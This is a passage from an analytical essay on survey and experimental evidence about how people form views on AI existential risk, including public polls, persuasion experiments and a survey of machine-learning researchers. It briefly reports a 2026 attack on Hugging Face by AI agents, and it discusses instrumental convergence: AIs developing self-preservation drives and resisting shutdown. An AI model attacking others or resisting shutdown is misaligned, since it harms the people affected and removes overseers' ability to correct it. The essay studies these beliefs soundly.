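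Thirteen of the 217 respondents had found two parts of this community separately, such as LessWrong and the charity evaluator GiveWell, and only later learned that they were connected. Open Phil hadn't asked about this, so the true number is probably higher. Selection is the more natural explanation for these people, since someone who found the community in two separate ways would probably have found it even if one of them hadn't existed.

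The 2024 Effective Altruism Survey had a larger sample, roughly 1,850 people according to Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* Respondents most often first heard of effective altruism from personal contacts (17.9%), followed by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours (15.8%) and books, articles and blog posts (12.7%). LessWrong was the most common source in 2014, at 39.1%, but had fallen below 10% by 2024. In a 2024 survey of 279 LessWrong users, 22% had found the site through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a fan novel by Yudkowsky.

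People's first sources are correlated with their later priorities, at least in some cases. In an earlier edition of the Effective Altruism Survey, 26% of the people who favoured work on AI or the long-term future had first heard of effective altruism through LessWrong, compared with 12% of the whole sample. This difference fits all three explanations. LessWrong may have given them a vivid first picture of AI risk or led them to more writing about it, but people who enjoy long arguments about AI were also more likely to be on LessWrong in the first place.

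80,000 Hours ranks AI well above other causes, but this doesn't seem to have pushed out its recruits' other concerns. In the 2022 survey, 28.6% of them gave global poverty the highest possible rating, compared with 28.7% of all respondents. For animal welfare, the figures were 9.6% and 11.8%. Its recruits may still have rated AI higher than other people did, but these figures are evidence against the idea that a first source fixes someone's priorities.

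Many people also change their priorities after they join the movement. Rethink Charity found in the 2019 survey that 42% of respondents had switched to a different cause, and that most of those, more than a fifth of the sample, had moved towards the long-term future and existential risk. This is difficult to reconcile with strong anchoring on the cause that first attracted them. It fits path dependence better, because a person who joins to fight poverty will keep meeting people and reading articles concerned with AI. But people who disliked the movement's turn towards AI may have left before the survey, which would make switching in that direction look more common than it was.

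The first source is also only one influence among several. Respondents to the 2024 survey who picked at least one important influence on their getting involved picked 3.7 on average. Of these respondents, 59.2% picked 80,000 Hours, nearly four times the share who had first heard of effective altruism there. When Open Phil asked people to list the factors that had most increased the good they could expect to do, only 45–50% of the 867 answers were clearly connected to effective altruism or related ideas and communities. Others concerned family or temperament. These answers suggest that much of what shaped these people came before any first source or had nothing to do with it, although Open Phil was not asking why people believe in AI risk.

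### Why these answers are hard to interpret

In 2022, Apart Research, an AI safety organisation, ran a survey that came closer to testing whether first impressions last. It asked people in the effective altruism and rationalist communities how they had first heard of AI safety and what they thought of it then and now. Apart planned to publish the results on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, but they don't seem to have appeared. A commenter on *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* offered to privately share a 70-person survey about "what converted you", which is probably the same one.

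Even the full results would have depended on respondents' memories. One person who gave up on Apart's questionnaire didn't know when they had first heard of AI safety, because they had picked it up gradually. Others may remember the source that impressed them and forget a film or news story they saw years earlier. Someone who now finds AI risk convincing may remember their first reaction as more favourable than it was.

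How organisers recruit respondents also affects the results. When analysts removed people who had reached the 2024 Effective Altruism Survey through 80,000 Hours, the share who had first heard of effective altruism there fell from 15.8% to 11.5%. Doing the same for the blog Astral Codex Ten lowered its share from 8.4% to 4.6%. An organiser of a 2021 survey of people interested in AI safety estimated that half of the respondents came from the audience of Rob Miles, who makes videos on the subject. If that survey had included a question about first sources, YouTube would probably have looked very important.

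Survey data mostly leave out people who lost interest, and they leave out more of them for some routes than for others. In the 2024 survey, 19.9% of highly engaged respondents had first heard of effective altruism from a personal contact, compared with 15.6% of less engaged ones. For Astral Codex Ten, the figures were 5.4% and 11.9%. Friends and blogs could be equally persuasive and still produce this whole difference, because the blog advertised the survey. A casual reader could easily end up in the sample, while someone who once heard about effective altruism from a friend and then forgot about it would probably never see the survey.

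There is no comparison group either. The 22% figure for people who found LessWrong through the Harry Potter novel doesn't show how many of the novel's readers never visited the site, or visited and thought it was nonsense. A book that draws in one reader in ten thousand can top a list of sources if enough people read it. There is even less data on sceptics, since nobody seems to have asked machine-learning researchers who dismiss AI risk where they first heard of it. Surveys of newcomers to AI safety courses would reach people earlier, but the published results from 61 people connected with one such course, AGI Safety Fundamentals, are about what they planned to do next.

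No published study appears to have followed people from the time they first heard about AI risk to see whether the source mattered. Researchers could assign the first source at random, as they do in experiments that present an argument, and then check what participants read and believed a year later. They would need participants who had not already heard of AI risk, and such people are becoming harder to find.

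### What the public names without a prompt

Since December 2022 the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tracks public awareness, has asked Americans to list three events that could cause human extinction within 100 years. It counts anyone who mentions AI, robots or computers as aware of the risk. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, put a similar open question to 1,452 British adults in 2024. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), YouGov instead showed 1,128 Americans a list of eleven threats, from nuclear war to a zombie apocalypse, and let them pick up to three.

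| Date | Country | Method | Chose or named AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | US | Unprompted | 7% | Existential Risk Observatory |
| April 2023 | US | Unprompted | 12% | Existential Risk Observatory |
| 2023 | Britain | From a list | about 17% | YouGov, cited by Rethink Priorities |
| April 2024 | US | Unprompted | 15% | Existential Risk Observatory |
| July–August 2024 | Britain | Unprompted | 9% | Rethink Priorities |
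| August 2025 | US | From a list | 16% | YouGov |
| December 2025 | US | Unprompted | 24% | Existential Risk Observatory |
| Later in 2026 | US | Unprompted | 34% | Existential Risk Observatory |

In Britain, almost twice as many people picked AI from a list of threats as named it in answer to an open question. The reverse was true of climate change, which 38% picked and 58% named. Rethink Priorities points out that nearly everyone who answered the open question gave three threats, whereas people with a list picked about two, so an open question should normally produce higher figures. It suggests that AI was an exception because people either don't think of it until they see it on a list, or think of it but worry about looking silly.

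The American figures seem to contradict this, since more people named AI in December 2025 than had picked it from a list that August. But the two surveys are hard to compare. The Observatory surveys only about 300 people, all from the online platform Prolific, and asks each for three answers, whereas YouGov weighted its sample to match the adult population, and its respondents again picked about two threats each. It is safer to compare the Observatory's surveys with one another. The rise from 24% to 34% is larger than chance would usually produce in samples of that size. The Observatory doesn't consider the 34% very meaningful on its own, but it thinks awareness has grown.

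Someone who doesn't name AI may still have heard of the danger and be worried about it, because people could name only three threats. In Rethink Priorities' survey, supporters of the right-wing party Reform UK tended to be the most likely to name AI. The researchers suspect that this is partly because those voters seldom named climate change, which left room for another threat. Republicans in YouGov's poll likewise picked climate change much less often than Democrats (12% against 56%) and AI somewhat more often (18% against 12%).

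Neither the Observatory nor Rethink Priorities reports where the people who named AI had come across the idea. The Observatory guesses that faster progress in AI and heavy coverage of AI systems going rogue in the summer of 2026 caused the latest rise. If so, many Americans have recently come across AI risk without looking for it. Selection would then explain less about them than about someone who found LessWrong through a fan novel.

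Most people who hear about AI risk may never go on to a second source. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% of 3,008 registered American voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of the voters thought extinction likely and left AI off that list, so even people who accept the idea rarely treat it as a priority.

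## Do arguments and the people who make them change minds?

The effect of an argument is easier to test than that of a first source, because researchers can ask people for an estimate, present the argument and ask again the same evening. Greg Kestin, a physicist at Harvard, and Nate Soares did this on 11 March 2026 at a public lecture attended by about 180 people, and reported the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. The lecture was on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote with Yudkowsky. Soares made his case for about 13 minutes. Kestin then spent about 35 minutes drawing out the arguments and raising objections, for example that language models may be better at interpreting human goals because they learn from human data. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

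The poll used Grace and colleagues' broad question about extinction or similar disempowerment, but added the assumption that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven ranges, from under 5% to above 95%. Kestin and Soares matched the answers that 89 people gave before and after the event. When each answer is counted as the midpoint of its range, the mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people moved to a higher range, six moved to a lower one, and 54 stayed in the same range.

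People who had heard less about the subject beforehand were more likely to move up. The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing.

| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Stayed | Moved down | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
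| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |

The groups started with similar estimates, and the newcomers finished with higher ones. The others may have moved less because they had already taken the arguments into account, but this does not fully explain the result. If the newcomers were only catching up, they should have started lower than the others and finished level with them. They may have overshot, because they had heard Soares's case but knew few of the replies to it.

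The experts' result is weak evidence because there were only ten of them, they described themselves as experts, and only two changed their answers. Even if each expert had been as likely to move up as the people who knew a great deal, there would be about a one in twelve chance that none of the ten did.

There was no control group, so we don't know how many people would have changed their answers after an hour of talk about something else. Random changes should go both ways, though, and the split was a lopsided 29 to 6. Social pressure is harder to dismiss because, although the poll was anonymous, people had just listened to a speaker who wanted them to be more worried. About half of the audience is also missing from the matched sample, including 40 people who answered only the first poll, some of whom may have left unconvinced.

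The audience was not typical. Before Soares spoke, 93% of the matched group already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. Soares was also measuring the effect of his own speech. He and Kestin acknowledge most of these limits. Average confidence also rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, with the largest increase among people who had known little, and they interpret this as further evidence that people had updated their beliefs. But a good speaker could produce that increase even with unsound arguments.

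### One argument at a time

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes a similar test on members of the American public who had not chosen to attend a lecture. AI Impacts ran four rounds with about 570 people, 500 of them in the main round. Each person estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or substantially disempower humanity. They then read one of eleven short texts, rated how compelling it was, and gave a second estimate.

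In the main round, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% gave the same answer. The average rise was about 1.3 percentage points, roughly a fifth of the change at Harvard. AI Impacts calls the polls small and scrappy and did not analyse them carefully.

Even the direction of the change depended on whether people also saw counterarguments. AI Impacts at first listed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 didn't change them. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments in later rounds, estimates rose overall. The numbers are small and the comparison is between rounds, but the results suggest that a short sceptical text can move people at least as easily as a short alarming one. The Harvard audience also heard objections, but Soares was there to answer them.

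One of the eleven texts was a control. AI Impacts introduced it as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but it was only an argument that AI might contribute substantially to music production. It was among the three texts least effective at raising risk estimates, yet respondents rated it the third most compelling, perhaps because they agreed with its claim about music. How compelling people found a text was a poor guide to whether it would make them more worried. One respondent, for example, rated an argument 4 out of 5 for being compelling but lowered their estimate from 26% to 0%.

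The results also depended on whether respondents entered their answers with a text box, a slider or buttons showing ranges. Those with sliders changed their estimates much more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to hit the same number twice. Those with buttons gave substantially lower estimates to begin with, perhaps because buttons for "under 1%" and "1–5%" made small answers seem acceptable. If most changes were small, considered adjustments, people with buttons should have changed their answers less often than people who typed a number, because some buttons covered ranges as wide as 5–25%. They changed them about as often, so some of the movement was probably noise.

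The argument from expert opinion did worst, although campaigners often use it in public. The argument was that experts gave human extinction a substantial probability, such as 5%. But across the polls, respondents' starting estimates had an average of 24% and a median of 11%. As a reader of the results pointed out, people who moved towards the experts' figure would usually have had to lower their own. They may have deferred to the experts, as intended.

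*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three randomised experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some saw five headlines about existential threats from AI, others saw headlines about its immediate harms or benefits, and a control group saw none. In two of the experiments, the existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause such a catastrophe by 0.28 and 0.25 points on a five-point scale. The evidence was weaker when the question used a ten-point scale. Because participants were assigned to groups at random, the headlines almost certainly caused the rise on the five-point scale. The rise can't be converted into a probability, because the question asked how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" the harm.

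Hoes and Gilardi also tested whether talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms, as some AI ethics researchers complain. They found no consistent sign that it does, and respondents remained more concerned about immediate harms throughout. The result is reassuring about newspaper readers' attention, but the complaint is also that such talk diverts money and talent, which the experiments did not cover.

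Reading longer material does not clearly change people's views more. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 97 people excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and major harms from AI. Afterwards, the readers saw AI's effect on society more negatively and had less faith in safety testing. The evidence was too weak to show whether their views had changed on the question closest to AI risk, which was whether humans might lose control of AI. Another 718 people read neutral articles about AI, and describing the systems in human terms made little difference.

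Effects look much larger when researchers ask people whether they have changed their minds. *Effective AI Outreach* describes a pilot in which participants spent an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic risks, and 79% then reported being more concerned. By comparison, only 20% of AI Impacts' respondents raised their estimates after reading an argument. The materials differed, but people who are asked whether a warning they just read worried them can easily guess the expected answer.

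### What machine-learning researchers liked to read

None of these experiments focused on machine-learning researchers, whose views are central to the disagreement. In 2022 Vael Gates and a colleague recruited 28 of them from authors at three leading conferences and asked them to rate eight introductions to AI safety. *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* reports that they preferred technical pieces, mostly by other machine-learning researchers. Jacob Steinhardt's essays on how AI systems change as they grow came first. An essay by Ajeya Cotra on why AI may be hard to align came second to last, and a talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on AI that seeks power came last, although people in effective altruism tend to like both.

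The researchers wanted to hear from people who worked on AI. They asked for realism and empirical evidence, and disliked philosophical approaches and an emphasis on fear. They preferred Steinhardt's essays, but everyone read the pieces in the same order and knew who had written them, so they may have preferred his for their content or because he was a colleague.

Gates's study asked researchers how much they liked and agreed with each piece and how informative they found it, but not whether their estimates of AI risk had changed. One commenter noted that some of the best-liked pieces were less emphatic about existential risk, while Carlsmith and Cotra addressed it most directly. Gentle introductions may be popular because readers have to accept less. Field later ran a reading experiment with AI experts. Gates's ranking is now mainly of historical interest because all the readings date from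 2022 or earlier, when advocates had little evidence from real systems to offer researchers who wanted it. The attack on Hugging Face by AI agents in July 2026 is much closer to the evidence those researchers wanted.

Members of the public also seem to prefer something concrete. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans to choose repeatedly among 18 messages about AI, to learn which would make them most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative. Messages about jobs and children ranked highest, and those about existential risk ranked lowest. Several of the researchers work for organisations that want to mobilise the public, so they studied what motivates people to act rather than what people believe. People could find the messages about existential risk believable and still prefer to act on jobs. The method also only ranks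 messages against one another.

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that members of the AI safety community are unusual because warnings of mortal danger moved them to act. If so, the community formed partly through selection. Many people would have heard the same warning, and the few who responded strongly to it became the community. The warning would then have changed members' minds, but not those of typical machine-learning researchers.

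### Does it matter who gives the warning?

In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) showed American voters statements about AI by five well-known people, with the names removed. Sixty percent agreed with Pope Leo's call for AI developers to cultivate moral discernment, and 32% agreed with the investor Marc Andreessen's claim that developing AI is a moral obligation. Because respondents didn't see the names, the Pope's authority can't explain that gap. To separate a messenger's effect from the message's, researchers have to keep the words the same and change the name attached to them. Repeating the survey with names on half of the statements would show how much the Pope's authority adds.

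*Data for Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, 2026) describes an experiment that varied the source of a message. In April 2026, 635 Chinese adults looked for 40 seconds at a mock social media post about an AI risk, randomly attributed to scientists, a government, an AI company, traditional media, a popular science influencer or an AI. Participants rated the post's credibility, their fear of AI and their trust in AI and in science. The published dataset includes a description of the design but no findings, and the listed measures don't include an estimate of the chance of catastrophe. No published experiment seems to have varied who warns of an AI catastrophe and then measured how much such estimates changed.

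Less direct evidence suggests that company heads are weak messengers for part of the public. In late July 2026 the consultancy Engagious played messages about AI to focus groups of conservatives and liberals, who turned a dial to show their reactions. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. For the August groups, Engagious replaced the three men's warnings with the story of the Hugging Face attack, which most participants had not heard of. Engagious reports that the story had a sizable persuasive effect and horrified many participants.

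These were focus groups, and Engagious gives no sample sizes. It also changed other parts of the script between rounds, for example by acknowledging that the danger sounds like science fiction. So the August result can't show how much of the improvement came from dropping the executives and how much came from the story. It does suggest that some people who discount a warning from Altman will listen to an account of what an OpenAI system did.

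Listeners have reasons to discount AI executives' warnings. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) quotes Steve Dowling, a former technology executive, who thinks the warnings are partly fundraising and partly self-justification. The article adds that the executives could simply be honest. A listener who can't tell which is true learns little from the warnings. A company's admission that its own system attacked someone is harder to explain as advertising.

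AI scientists may not be ideal messengers either. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) found that American adults viewed AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they doubted AI scientists' prudence. This might make an AI scientist's warning less credible. But someone who already thinks the field is reckless may be easy to persuade that its products are dangerous.

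Walter and colleagues also found that Democrats and Republicans disagreed less about AI scientists than about climate scientists. Party labels can matter a lot on subjects where people have already taken sides. An experiment in *Explaining Partisan Polarization in Vaccine Attitudes* found that corrections made vaccines seem less harmful to readers only when the source was from their own party. Solar geoengineering, which means cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight, is an emerging technology like AI, yet *Partisanship overcomes framing in shaping solar geoengineering perceptions* found that a speaker's party mattered more than how the speaker framed the message.

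A source can persuade people even when they consider it hostile. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss a mistaken belief about economic policy with ChatGPT. Telling people beforehand that the chatbot was biased against their party made it 28% less persuasive. A three-round conversation lets the source answer objections, unlike a single correction about vaccines.

How far these findings apply to AI risk depends on how partisan the subject becomes. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) wrote in March that AI had not become a strongly polarising issue in advanced democracies. But The Washington Times (2026) reported in May that Republicans now viewed AI companies much more favourably than Democrats did, whereas in 2024 the two groups had viewed them about equally well. If people's views of AI risk follow their views of the companies, their reactions to the same warning may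 start to depend on who gives it.

The messenger also affects how many people hear a warning. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that all the videos on the campaign group ControlAI's own YouTube channel got just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while a single video it paid another creator to make got 1.6 million. View counts don't measure persuasion, but even a slightly persuasive message can change more minds than a stronger one if its audience is 200 times as large.

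### How large and how lasting are the effects?

The 2026 summit attendees gave a mean estimate of 34%, and the AI researchers in the 2023 survey gave 16.2%. The two groups answered different questions, so the gap of about 18 points is only a rough benchmark. Odds are a fairer way to compare this gap with the six-point rise at Harvard, because six points is a bigger change from 5% than from 50%. The Harvard event multiplied the average odds of catastrophe by 1.3, from about 1.02 to 1 to about 1.32 to 1. The same multiplication would raise the researchers' mean from 16.2% to about 20%, closing about 4 of the 18 points.

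A single argument from AI Impacts would add only about one point, so closing the gap would take around 14, even if each worked as well as the first. The Harvard results suggest later arguments would have less effect, since people who already knew a great deal moved much less than newcomers. Still, someone who spends years in the AI safety community will hear far more than 14 arguments, and someone in a sceptical department for that long will hear many replies to them. Small effects in experiments therefore don't rule out a large influence over a career.

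Before Soares spoke, the Harvard audience's mean estimate was already about 34 points above the researchers'. Some of this difference probably came from the answer ranges, the years between the surveys and the assumption that companies would proceed unimpeded. But the difference was more than five times as large as the change during the event. Whatever had already worried these people, or drawn worried people to the lecture, probably mattered more than the lecture.

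None of these experiments shows whether the changes in people's views of AI risk lasted. The Harvard audience, AI Impacts' respondents and Hou and colleagues' readers all gave their second answers in the same session as their first, and Hoes and Gilardi report no follow-up. Even the adversarial collaboration between concerned and sceptical forecasters ran for only eight weeks.

The closest thing to evidence about how long changes of mind last comes from Gates's interviews with 97 AI researchers in early 2022, which covered the main arguments for AI risk. When Gates's team contacted them again five or six months later, 51% said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. These were long one-to-one conversations, which may persuade better than a paragraph on a screen. But the researchers were judging their own change of mind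 from memory, and a lasting effect could be anything from a new worry to a clearer objection. Kestin and Soares can't follow up with the 29 people who raised their estimates, because their poll was anonymous.

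## Are sceptical AI researchers simply unfamiliar with the arguments?

At the Harvard lecture, people who knew little about AI risk raised their estimates more than people who knew a lot. Machine-learning researchers who dismiss the risk might also change their minds if they heard the case for it. Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found that the least concerned were also the least familiar with AI safety concepts. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cites the survey as showing that experts disagree partly because their exposure to the main safety considerations differs. Field's data fit that explanation, but fit other explanations about as well.

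### Field's survey

Field emailed 1,090 people, and 111 (about 10%) answered. Most of those invited had written papers for the NeurIPS conference. Field also contacted about 100 PhD students, roughly 20 LinkedIn connections, and AI safety researchers who had taken part in the Cambridge ERA:AI fellowship, which funded the survey. Academics made up 66.3% of respondents, people in industry 16.3% and safety researchers 9.3%. These percentages fit a total of 86 people, not 111, which would mean that only eight respondents were safety researchers. Most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship.

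Respondents rated how well they knew four machine-learning concepts and four safety concepts, from "never heard of it" to "know it well". The machine-learning concepts ranged from the very general (machine learning algorithms and logistic regression) to the more specialised (empirical risk minimisation and Markov random fields). The safety concepts were:

- the AI alignment problem, which is how to make AI reliably pursue human values and interests
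- scalable oversight, meaning ways to check and control AI systems as they become more capable than people
- instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on, because these help with almost any goal
- coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed.

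Twenty-one percent of respondents said they knew instrumental convergence well or knew a fair amount about it, 16% knew a little, and the remaining 63% had either never heard of it or only heard of it. Field reports those last two answers together, so at least 37% had heard of the concept, and the share may have been much higher. Field's abstract mistakenly gives the share who had heard of it as 21%.

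Experts are also often unfamiliar with specialist terms from their own subject. Forty-one percent of respondents had at most heard of Markov random fields. People can also accept an idea without knowing its name. Fifty-one percent agreed that sufficiently advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts. If 63% barely knew that term, at least one respondent in seven must have agreed with the prediction without being familiar with the term.

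That prediction was one of nine statements that Field asked people to rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). To write them, Field had the language model Claude extract objections from 42 of Gates's interviews with AI researchers, then reworded the top nine. Some mention artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Field defined as AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists. The last three columns give each group's average rating.

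| Statement (shortened) | Agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs may have welfare that we should care about | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
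| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

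All nine averages for the safety researchers are whole numbers divided by seven, so they probably come from seven people.

### Tool or agent?

Field found that some of these beliefs tended to go together. People who thought the risks overstated were more likely to think future AIs will be tools without goals and that we can always turn them off. Field calls this view "AI as a controllable tool". People who expected self-preservation drives to emerge were more likely to think researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. Field calls this view "AI as an uncontrollable agent". Respondents who leaned towards the tool view tended to know less about safety concepts and to want AGI sooner.

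These clusters of beliefs don't divide respondents neatly into two camps. Since 77% thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, which is part of the agent view, and 43% thought such risks were overstated, which is part of the tool view, at least 20% agreed with both statements. The two are compatible because a the danger can be real and still be exaggerated.

The clusters suggest that whether future AI will have goals of its own may be a crux, meaning a question whose answer would change someone's mind about a larger one. If AI has no goals of its own, it has no reason to resist being turned off, and much of the case for worrying about loss of control fails. Two researchers could know every term on Field's list and still disagree about AI risk because they disagree about whether AI will have such goals.

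### How much does familiarity explain?

People who knew the concept of instrumental convergence better were a little less likely to think the risks overstated, with a correlation of −0.23. Squaring the correlation gives 0.05, so differences in familiarity account for about 5% of the variation in answers. With 111 people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.05 to −0.40. Field concludes that the link between unfamiliarity and low concern is strong, but this correlation is weak. But familiarity with four terms is a crude measure of whether someone knows the arguments, and a better measure might have produced a stronger link.

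Even the weak correlation may say little about most of the sample, because the few safety researchers were both familiar with the concepts and concerned about the risks. Suppose that within each group, knowing the concept had nothing to do with opinion. The safety researchers alone would still create a correlation across the whole sample:

correlation = share who are safety researchers × share who aren't × familiarity gap × opinion gap ÷ (spread of familiarity × spread of opinion)

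Most of these numbers come from Field's results. Safety researchers made up 9.3% of the sample. Their average agreement that the risks are overstated was 1.57, which is 1.73 lower than the average of about 3.3 for everyone else. The standard deviation of opinion was 1.19.

The figures for familiarity are assumptions. On a scale from 0 to 4, suppose the safety researchers scored 2 points higher than the others, which is the distance between having heard of a concept and knowing a fair amount about it. Suppose also that the spread of familiarity was 1.3. The correlation is then

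0.093 × 0.907 × 2 × (−1.73) ÷ (1.3 × 1.19) ≈ −0.19

If the familiarity gap is 2.5 points, the correlation is about −0.24, slightly stronger than Field's −0.23. If there were seven safety researchers among the 86 instead of eight, the range would be −0.17 to −0.21. So seven or eight safety researchers could produce most or all of the correlation, even if learning about instrumental convergence had never changed any academic's mind. This doesn't prove that they did, but recalculating the correlation without them would show how much of it remains.

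Another of Field's comparisons has the same problem. Only 15% of people familiar with scalable oversight agreed that we can always turn off AIs that behave badly, compared with 41% of the rest. About 23% of the sample, or 20 to 26 people, were familiar with the concept, so only three or four of them agreed. If any of the seven safety researchers had agreed, their average would have been higher than 1.29, so none of them did. If all seven knew the concept, leaving them out would raise the share who agreed from 15% to between 21% and 23%. That is still well below 41%, but with so few people left, the gap could be due to chance.

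Field also found that the most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with machine-learning concepts. A sceptic could use this to argue that people worry about AI because they don't understand how it works. Field's explanation is that concerned people focus more on future systems than on existing ones. But if a weak link between scepticism and unfamiliarity with safety terms shows that sceptics are ignorant, a weak link between concern and unfamiliarity with machine-learning terms should count against the concerned in the same way.

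### Four texts and little movement

Field also tested whether reading about AI risk changes experts' minds. Each respondent read one of four short texts, chosen at random, then rated the nine statements again. In one, Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, summarises fears about alignment. Another came from Bill Joy's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, an older warning that is mostly about other technologies. A third, from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, vividly describes a near-future scenario. The baseline was a WIRED article about blocking malicious uses of AI, which mentions neither AGI nor existential risk.

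Respondents became slightly more concerned after reading, but the changes were not statistically significant. They rated Russell's excerpt the most plausible and convincing. Field takes the small changes as evidence that the tool and agent views are robust, and suggests that people may be defensive or find it hard to update their beliefs.

The experiment was too small to show that. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 per text. If we assume that a person's ratings typically vary by about 0.8 points from one occasion to the next, a text would have to move opinion by about 0.7 points more than the WIRED article did for the experiment to detect the difference reliably. The existential headlines in Hoes and Gilardi's much larger experiments moved ratings by less than 0.3 points on a five-point scale. Field's experiment would probably have missed an effect of that size.

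Some of the comments Field published suggest that readers were unconvinced because they disagreed with the text. One reader complained that the writers "extrapolate naively from a graph". Another compared the reasoning to Ray Kurzweil's old forecasts, which extended the growth in computing power to the point where computers matched the brain. These readers had understood at least one argument and thought it was bad. However, Field selected the comments, so they don't show how common such objections were.

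### Ignorance, interest or disagreement?

A link between unfamiliarity and scepticism has at least three possible explanations. Researchers may be sceptical because they don't know the arguments. They may not know the arguments because they were never worried enough to look into them. Or they may have met the basic idea, found it unconvincing and seen no reason to learn the vocabulary. Any of these could produce Field's correlation, and different explanations could be true of different people.

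If ignorance causes scepticism, teaching the arguments to randomly chosen sceptics should make them more worried than a control group, and the change should last. Those who knew least beforehand should change their views most. Gates's 2022 interviews had no control group, but they show how researchers responded after hearing the arguments. Gates explained instrumental convergence in plain language, as the argument that highly intelligent systems would have an incentive to avoid being shut off and that this is dangerous. Of the 91 researchers who responded, 55 called the argument valid at some point and 36 never did. The most common objections were that designers would not give a system an objective that led to this behaviour, and that people or other AI systems would oversee it. The 36 who never called the argument valid had heard it explained, though they may not have known other arguments.

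Gates also asked about the argument that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended and that this is dangerous. Thirty of the roughly 57 researchers who had never heard of AI alignment called the argument valid, as did about 25 of the 39 or so who had. Prior knowledge made some difference, but about half of the newcomers accepted the argument as soon as they heard it. This gives some support to the view that sceptics only need to hear the case, though accepting an argument in conversation with the person presenting it is easier than changing one's estimate of the risk of catastrophe.

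Researchers who accept the argument don't always treat the problem as a priority, either. In their 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues showed some researchers a summary of Russell's argument that advanced AI will do exactly what people ask for instead of what they want. Fifty-four percent said it pointed to a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it was harder than other problems in AI. But respondents generally didn't think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems. Unfamiliarity can't explain that view, because they had just read the argument.

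Unfamiliarity doesn't reliably lead to low estimates either. In the same survey, researchers who had thought little about the subject still gave a median estimate of 5%, and newcomers at the Harvard event started with estimates similar to everyone else's.

If concern leads people to learn about AI safety, those who are worried at the start should go on to learn more than those who aren't. Testing this means asking the same researchers about their concern and their knowledge at least twice, perhaps at the beginning and end of a PhD. If early concern predicted later learning, but early knowledge did not predict later concern, that would favour this explanation over the idea that sceptics are unconcerned because they don't know the arguments. Field asked about familiarity only once, so the survey can't show whether concern or familiarity came first. This is a serious problem because worried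 people may have applied to the fellowship and then learned the terms there.

Sceptics who have considered the arguments and rejected them should be able to state them accurately and say where they go wrong. The philosopher David Thorstad clearly can. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates three increasingly strong claims that people often conflate: that power would help an agent achieve many different goals, that many intelligent agents would therefore pursue power, and that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. The argument for catastrophe needs the third claim. Thorstad points out that money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. He argues that the leading defences of instrumental convergence don't establish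 the third claim.

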